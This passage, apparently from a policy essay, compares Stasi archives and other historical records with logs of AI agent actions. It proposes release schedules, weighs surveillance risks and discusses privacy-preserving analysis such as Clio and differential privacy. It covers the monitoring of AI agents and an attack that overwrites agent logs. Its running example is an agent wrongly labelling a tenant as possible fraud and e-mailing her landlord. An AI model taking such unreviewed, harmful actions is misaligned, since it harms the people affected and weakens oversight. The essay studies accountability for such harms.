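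These laws can also expose the wrong people. In November 2025 a Washington judge ruled that pictures from number-plate cameras used by two cities were public records, although they showed where ordinary drivers had been. Several cities switched their cameras off. A request for "everything the agent did in March" would expose Ben's complaint and the illness of Anna's sister. Requests work best for questions about the office, such as how many fraud labels the agent proposed and how many its caseworkers rejected. The laws don't cover most private companies.

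### A schedule for the housing office

**Staged release** combines these rules by opening different parts of a record to different readers over time. Hungary staged its release by type of document, and people saw the accusation before the explanation. The housing office should instead stage its release by reader, and give each reader enough context to understand the parts they see.

Suppose the agent labels Anna "possible fraud" on 1 March 2027. The schedule below covers only actions that seriously affect someone. The office deletes routine entries after about a month.

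| Date | Who can read | What they get | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | Anna | The letter about the label and the e-mail | A fraud investigation that the letter would ruin |
| Within a month of her request | Anna | Her redacted copy of the record | The same |
| 30 April 2027 | Everyone | The number of actions in March by type, and how many people challenged | Counts below five, which the office combines |
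| 1 March 2028 | Approved researchers and reporters | Redacted records on their topic | Open investigations and lawsuits |
| 1 March 2037 | The city's archivist | All the remaining records, to choose a sample worth keeping | None; the office deletes the rest, apart from records under a hold or behind a label still in use |
| 1 March 2047 | Everyone | The sample, without names or identifying details | Entries that still identify someone |
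| 1 March 2127 | Everyone | The sample with names | Anyone who may still be alive |

Researchers get access after only one year because witnesses become unavailable sooner for AI records than they did for police files. Clara may change jobs within two years, and the developer may retire the model, after which nobody could rerun the agent. The general public can wait, since the monthly figures contain most of what it needs early. The 20-year date follows Britain's rule for government records. By then AI will probably be much better at identifying people from scattered details, so somebody should try to identify people in the sample this way before it goes online.

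A serious harm overrides the schedule. If Anna lost her flat on 10 June 2027 because of the label, the ombudsman would get the full record within 15 days, by 25 June. The office would have to publish an account of what went wrong within 90 days, by 8 September, without naming Anna unless she agreed.

The office may ask for more secrecy but should never approve its own request. The ombudsman could delay Anna's letter for three months and renew the delay once, so she would hear by 1 September 2027 at the latest. For the later dates, the ombudsman could allow one extension of up to a year. After that, only a court could extend the delay, for a year at a time and for no more than five years in total. Researchers would get the last of the March 2027 records by 1 March 2033. These lengths are judgements, and no archive has shown that one year is better than two.

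Each extension should cover only the entries that would do harm if opened, and the ombudsman should publish the reason for it. The Hungarian draft is a useful model. It listed the grounds on which a file could stay classified, and ministers who kept one secret against the review committee's advice had to tell the government. NAIH pointed out that the list included national security but left out defence and crime prevention, so a short list can miss a genuine reason. For a housing office, three grounds should be enough: somebody's safety, an open investigation, and an unfixed security flaw.

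Before each public release, someone outside the office should spot-check the entries, especially their role labels, against the originals. Entries that fail stay closed until the office corrects them, while the rest open on time. If the office asks for an extension and the ombudsman hasn't ruled on it by the due date, researchers get the records anyway. This gives the office a reason to apply early and keeps the ombudsman from prolonging the secrecy by not responding.

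## Where does the comparison fail?

The lessons so far depend on police files and AI action records having a similar structure. The two also differ in important ways, each of which weakens some of the lessons.

### Purpose, ownership and copies

The Stasi kept files to control people, while operators keep action records mostly to run a service and find out what went wrong. A housing office has good reason to know that Anna's boiler is broken. This difference weakens the case for copying the strictest German rules, such as the ban on using what the Stasi learned by spying, and for spending heavily on openness. The East German state wronged people just by opening files on them, but an AI agent wrongs nobody by passing a repair request to a plumber. Anna has a claim to an explanation because of the fraud label and the e-mail.

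Secret police officers had also lost power before most people could read their files, whereas AI companies and their customers are still in business and have a stake in what their records reveal. In July 2026 the New York Times and other publishers asked a judge to sanction OpenAI, accusing it of deleting ChatGPT logs and hiding for two years that it had tools to search ChatGPT's output for their content, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. These are an opponent's accusations, but if they are true, the publishers did not know that the search tools existed. The archivists in Berlin at least knew about the Stasi's card indexes, even though they struggled to understand them.

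An organisation that expects outsiders to read its records may put less in them. Shi and DiFranzo cite research suggesting that record-keeping for accountability can change how people work, raise fears of surveillance and provoke resistance. Clara might start discussing doubtful cases by phone. We can't learn from the archives how to prevent this, because the officers had stopped writing by the time the files opened.

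However, an organisation that still exists can correct its mistakes. The housing office can withdraw Anna's label, while the Stasi archive can only help people prove what happened to them. For AI, it is therefore more important to notify people early, and less important to open records decades later, than the archives suggest.

The Stasi's files stopped growing in 1990, so archivists could measure the collection and the law could require private holders to hand over every copy. AI action logs are still growing every day, and copies are created by default. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) notes that the company running an agent and the provider of each tool it uses may both log the same action. In September 2026 two ChatGPT users sued OpenAI, alleging that "strangers" at other companies review millions of conversations without users' consent (Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review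 Millions Of Private Chats*).

No single custodian could gather every copy of an AI agent's logs, so Germany's central archive is a poor model for them. An operator would have to impose its rules on each recipient by contract, or share only encrypted copies. The original logs are often insecure too. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most agents keep a simple log file that a malicious add-on can overwrite.

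### Who takes the blame?

Post-communist states could dismiss informers, expose them or invite them to confess. An AI agent has no career or reputation to lose, so the trust experiments about Mr Novak are little help in deciding what to do with one. An agent is easier to deal with in some ways, because a developer can correct a fault in every copy it runs. Developers can also design agents to record their own activities automatically, which, as *Governing AI Agents* (2025) notes, they can't do with human agents.

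The blame is then likely to fall on whoever appears in the log, even if they did very little. Heal (2026), in slides on the New Zealand privacy commissioner's website, gives the example of an audit trail that attributes an agent's action to a user who was at lunch. Clara was at her desk, but her click may not mean much more. Shi and DiFranzo warn that constant requests for approval lead to habit and fatigue, and that a request comes too late if the agent has already sent the message.

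The lessons from vetting therefore need to change. An informer's file recorded what the informer had done. With an AI agent, it is often more important to know who let it e-mail landlords and who decided that one click was enough. The action record should identify those people too, because otherwise the investigation will probably end with Clara.

### Would the records become a surveillance archive?

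A more basic objection is that nobody should create such detailed records in the first place. If operators logged everything that AI agents did for a billion people, they would build a larger surveillance archive than any secret police had.

*Visibility into AI Agents* warns that its own logging proposals could threaten people's privacy. As agents take over people's tasks, information about the agents becomes information about the people. Agents may also be easier to monitor than humans because their actions pass through the company that runs them. That company, or a government, could abuse this access.

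ChatGPT users expressed a similar fear in 2025. Gizmodo reports that one called the court order to preserve OpenAI's logs a "nationwide mass surveillance program". Judge Ona Wang rightly rejected this description, since the order preserved evidence for a lawsuit and did not let officials browse the logs. But once a company has kept the data, another court or government can demand it for a different purpose.

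Such an archive would cost little to store. If a billion people each had an agent that took 20 actions a day, and each log entry took up one kilobyte, about as much as a long paragraph, the logs would total roughly 20 terabytes a day, which fits on one large external hard drive. Entries that included everything the agent had read would be much bigger, but still affordable to store. By contrast, the Stasi needed tens of thousands of staff to build a central card file on six million people.

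Collecting records with good intentions does little to prevent their later misuse. Before the Second World War, Dutch towns recorded residents' religion for ordinary administrative reasons, and the German occupiers used the registers to find Jews. In 1943 members of the resistance set fire to Amsterdam's registry. Some of the safeguards suggested earlier, particularly the index of names, would also help a future secret police.

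### Collecting less, or storing it elsewhere

The simplest reply is to collect less. Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, argued that companies that really cared about privacy would collect less data, and that they should keep it only as long as they need to (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert*). *Visibility into AI Agents* proposes collecting more information about risky activities and less about others. It also suggests that software could check an agent's actions as they happen without storing them.

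Live checks work only for problems the software can recognise immediately, and Anna's fraud label would have looked like routine work. Her office needs to keep a full record for a short time, then retain only the evidence behind serious actions, as the retention rules above would require. If one action in a thousand is serious, the 20 billion daily entries in the example shrink to 20 million, plus the entries that explain them. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) also recommends encrypting selected fields, but acknowledges that nobody has fully worked out how to do this for logs that several organisations must be able to piece together.

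Another reply is that the records could stay on the user's own device, or a trusted representative could decide who may use them, which would avoid one enormous central store. Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* calls control over when, how and where a system stores such data a key challenge. It mentions Microsoft's trouble with Recall, a Windows feature that takes regular snapshots of the user's screen.

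Users could also do some of the checking themselves. A tool called AudAgent compares an agent's actions with the company's privacy policy or the user's own preferences, and flags risky ones (RIT's *New privacy tool helps detect when AI agents become double agents*).

These ideas suit personal assistants better than they suit the housing office's agent. The office is the user of that agent, so it would keep the evidence about Anna. A private user whose agent had harmed someone could also delete the log. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the data still passes through those servers.

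### Clio and analysis that returns only aggregates

A third reply is to let people study the logs without reading them. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system of this kind, which Anthropic built to study conversations with its Claude models.

Clio first has a model describe each conversation briefly, leaving out private details. Software converts the descriptions into lists of numbers, which are similar for similar descriptions, and uses them to group the conversations. It discards groups with too few conversations or user accounts. A model then writes a title and summary for each remaining group. Another check removes any summary that contains private information, and analysts see only what is left.

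In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio assigned 94 per cent to the right category, compared with 5 per cent for random guessing. An audit of its output from 5,000 real conversations found no groups with private data. Processing 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. If the housing office used something similar, it might discover, without anyone opening Anna's record, that its agent often labels tenants after reading about an illness.

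But the same system can also find individuals. Anthropic runs it differently when it is looking for people who break its rules:

| | Research on how people use Claude | Search for misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Small groups | Discarded | Kept |
| Final check for private information | Yes | No |
| Link to user accounts | No | Possible |
| Who sees the results | Analysts | A few authorised staff |

Anthropic has good reasons for the second version, which helped it find a network of automated accounts producing spam. But only settings and access rules separate studying a population from watching its members, and a government that took over such a system could change both. At the price above, analysing a billion conversations would cost about $490,000.

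Clio can't replace detailed records either. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't useful for finding rare events, however serious. It would probably have missed the false tip to the Philadelphia police.

Anthropic has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights and let outsiders use it. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports on studies by teams at Stanford, Oxford and METR. Each team chose its own questions and received aggregate results from about 250,000 conversations. The Stanford team found that people delegated tasks with serious consequences in over half of the conversations.

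The researchers never saw a conversation, which protected users but made mistakes hard to catch. A badly worded question can put conversations into misleading categories, and Anthropic removed all answers to one of Oxford's questions because it suspected this had happened. If researchers ask what went wrong in each conversation, the model will report a problem even in the good ones. A housing office that relied on such summaries could badly misjudge its agent, so somebody needs permission to check a sample against the original conversations.

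Experts disagree about how well the system protects privacy. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) reports that a group at Imperial College London had two weeks to identify people from the published results and identified nobody. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) argues that this audit assumed too weak an attacker. It describes an attack on a local copy of Clio that recovered the medical history from up to 65 per cent of the artificial medical chats targeted. Anthropic considers this kind of attack possible but far too difficult to be worth the effort. The experiment shows that several imperfect filters in a row don't guarantee privacy, though it doesn't show that anyone has attacked real users this way.

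Annamalai and colleagues want formal guarantees, which they say a system called Urania already provides. The best-known kind is differential privacy. Let D be a set of records, D′ the same set without one person's data, and M the method of analysis. For every possible set of results S, the method must satisfy:

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S]

The same must hold with D and D′ swapped. A smaller ε gives more privacy but less accurate results. If ε is 0.1, including Anna's data can make any result at most about 11 per cent more likely, whatever else an attacker knows about her. For a simple count, the usual method would then add or subtract a random amount, about 10 on average. A national count of 40,000 fraud labels would barely change, but a housing office's count of 40 could come out as 28 or 53.

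Aggregate analysis can therefore reduce how many people read the logs, but the logs still exist, and Anna can't use aggregate results to answer her questions about her own case. The surveillance objection is strong enough to rule out keeping everything for years, but it is much weaker against keeping detailed records of the few actions that seriously affect someone. Without those records, Anna would lose her evidence, while companies could still keep users' conversations for their own purposes.

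### What machine reading changes

The Stasi archive's protections developed when people had to do most of the searching. A reader would have needed a great many helpers to find every mention of an illness in 112 kilometres of paper. AI is removing that obstacle, as with the Nazi Party's membership cards.

The US National Archives put its microfilm copies of the cards online in March 2026. Dasanaike then downloaded and transcribed the collection in less than a week, using one of Google's cheaper Gemini models. Many of the 16.3 million images were blank or showed the backs of cards, and about 3.4 million yielded a name and membership details.

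For comparison, the Arolsen Archives, which document Nazi persecution, have three volunteers index each document and an employee settle disagreements. Four documents can take up to four people an hour (Arolsen Archives' *#everynamecounts uses AI to uncover information on victims of Nazi persecution*). At that rate, 3.4 million cards would take one person about 2,000 years of full-time work. Party cards may be easier to read than some of Arolsen's documents, but not by enough to change the scale of the work.

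A research assistant also transcribed several hundred cards by hand to check the model's output. The model got every membership number right and was highly accurate on names and birth dates. It did worse on occupations and addresses, and often missed the local party branch even where a person could read it. Arolsen Archives' *AI helps reconstruct individual fates* reports that traditional text recognition is around 80 per cent accurate and that the archives require over 99 per cent. In a collection this size, even one serious error per hundred cards would mean 34,000 wrong records.

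Dasanaike then linked party members to US censuses, and linked the emigrants' descendants to modern voter and donation records. A party card from the 1930s can now lead to a living descendant who never joined the party.

The German weekly Die Zeit used AI to build a search page for the same cards within weeks, and people have used it for millions of searches. The models sometimes invented text, and readers' reports helped the newspaper correct hundreds of records, according to GIJN's *One Name at a Time*. Readers can help with these cards because a family can recognise a grandfather's party card, but relying on them would work badly for AI action records that the affected people don't know about.

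People could legally consult the originals of these cards in the Bundesarchiv from 1994 under its ordinary rules, as Hollmann explains in *Das Zeugnis der Quellen*. Yet requests to the archive rose sharply from April 2026, after the new search tools appeared. The effort of asking had evidently put many people off.

The Netherlands faced the same change before its records went online. Its archive on suspected wartime collaborators also contains a great deal about victims, but readers of the paper files could search only by a suspect's name, according to Officiële bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's publications site. The national archive planned to let anyone search the full text online from January 2025. The data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, objected that the files contain highly sensitive information, some of it about living people.

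The government kept the access restrictions in place for 2025 and then for another year (Staatscourant, *Toelichting bij het besluit tot het stellen van beperkingen aan de openbaarheid*, 2025). In January 2026 it sent parliament a bill that would allow such archives online under conditions, according to a briefing published by Officiële bekendmakingen (2026). The contents of the files had not changed, but online publication would have let a victim's neighbour find in seconds what had been buried in a suspect's file.

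AI action records never had this protection, because they are digital from the start. An employee who can query a model that reads the whole log can get a list of every tenant with a sick relative by asking one question, without exporting or even opening a file. Limits on files and downloads are therefore not enough, and the controls on readers described earlier must also cover the questions they ask and the answers they get.

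Machine reading also helps the people in the records. The housing office could quickly find every entry about Anna, including those that mention her only as "the tenant upstairs". Public bodies would have less excuse to refuse requests on the grounds that searching takes too long. A person should still check the matches, since a model could confuse Anna with another tenant.

### Would another precedent fit better?

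Flight recorders are a closer match in some ways. They run automatically on machines that are still in service. Under international rules, the purpose of an accident investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame. That is a better model for Clara's approval than vetting, because staff who don't fear punishment are more likely to explain what happened. But a flight recorder contains almost nothing about people outside the aircraft, and passengers have no right to see the data.

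Financial trading is closer to AI agent activity in volume, since computers make many of the trades. *Visibility into AI Agents* notes that US regulators collect identifying information on traders above a certain size so that they can combine data from different brokers. A similar threshold could determine which AI agents need detailed records. But traders choose to enter a market that they know regulators are watching, and Ben, who wanted a quiet night, made no such choice.

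Medical records come closest to what Anna needs. Hospitals keep them to help the patient, and the patient has a right to see them while staff are still using them. In the United States, if a hospital refuses to change an entry, the patient can add a statement of disagreement, and the hospital must include the statement or an accurate summary whenever it later discloses the entry. Hospitals also have to control their own staff's access to records. In *I v. Finland* (2008), the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Finland because a hospital could not establish who had read the records of a nurse with HIV.

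However, a medical record is mainly about one patient, who knows about the treatment and can ask for the file, whereas an AI action record may cover several people with conflicting interests, some of whom have never heard of the agent. For Anna's sister and Ben, who appear in a record about somebody else, the police files are the better precedent.
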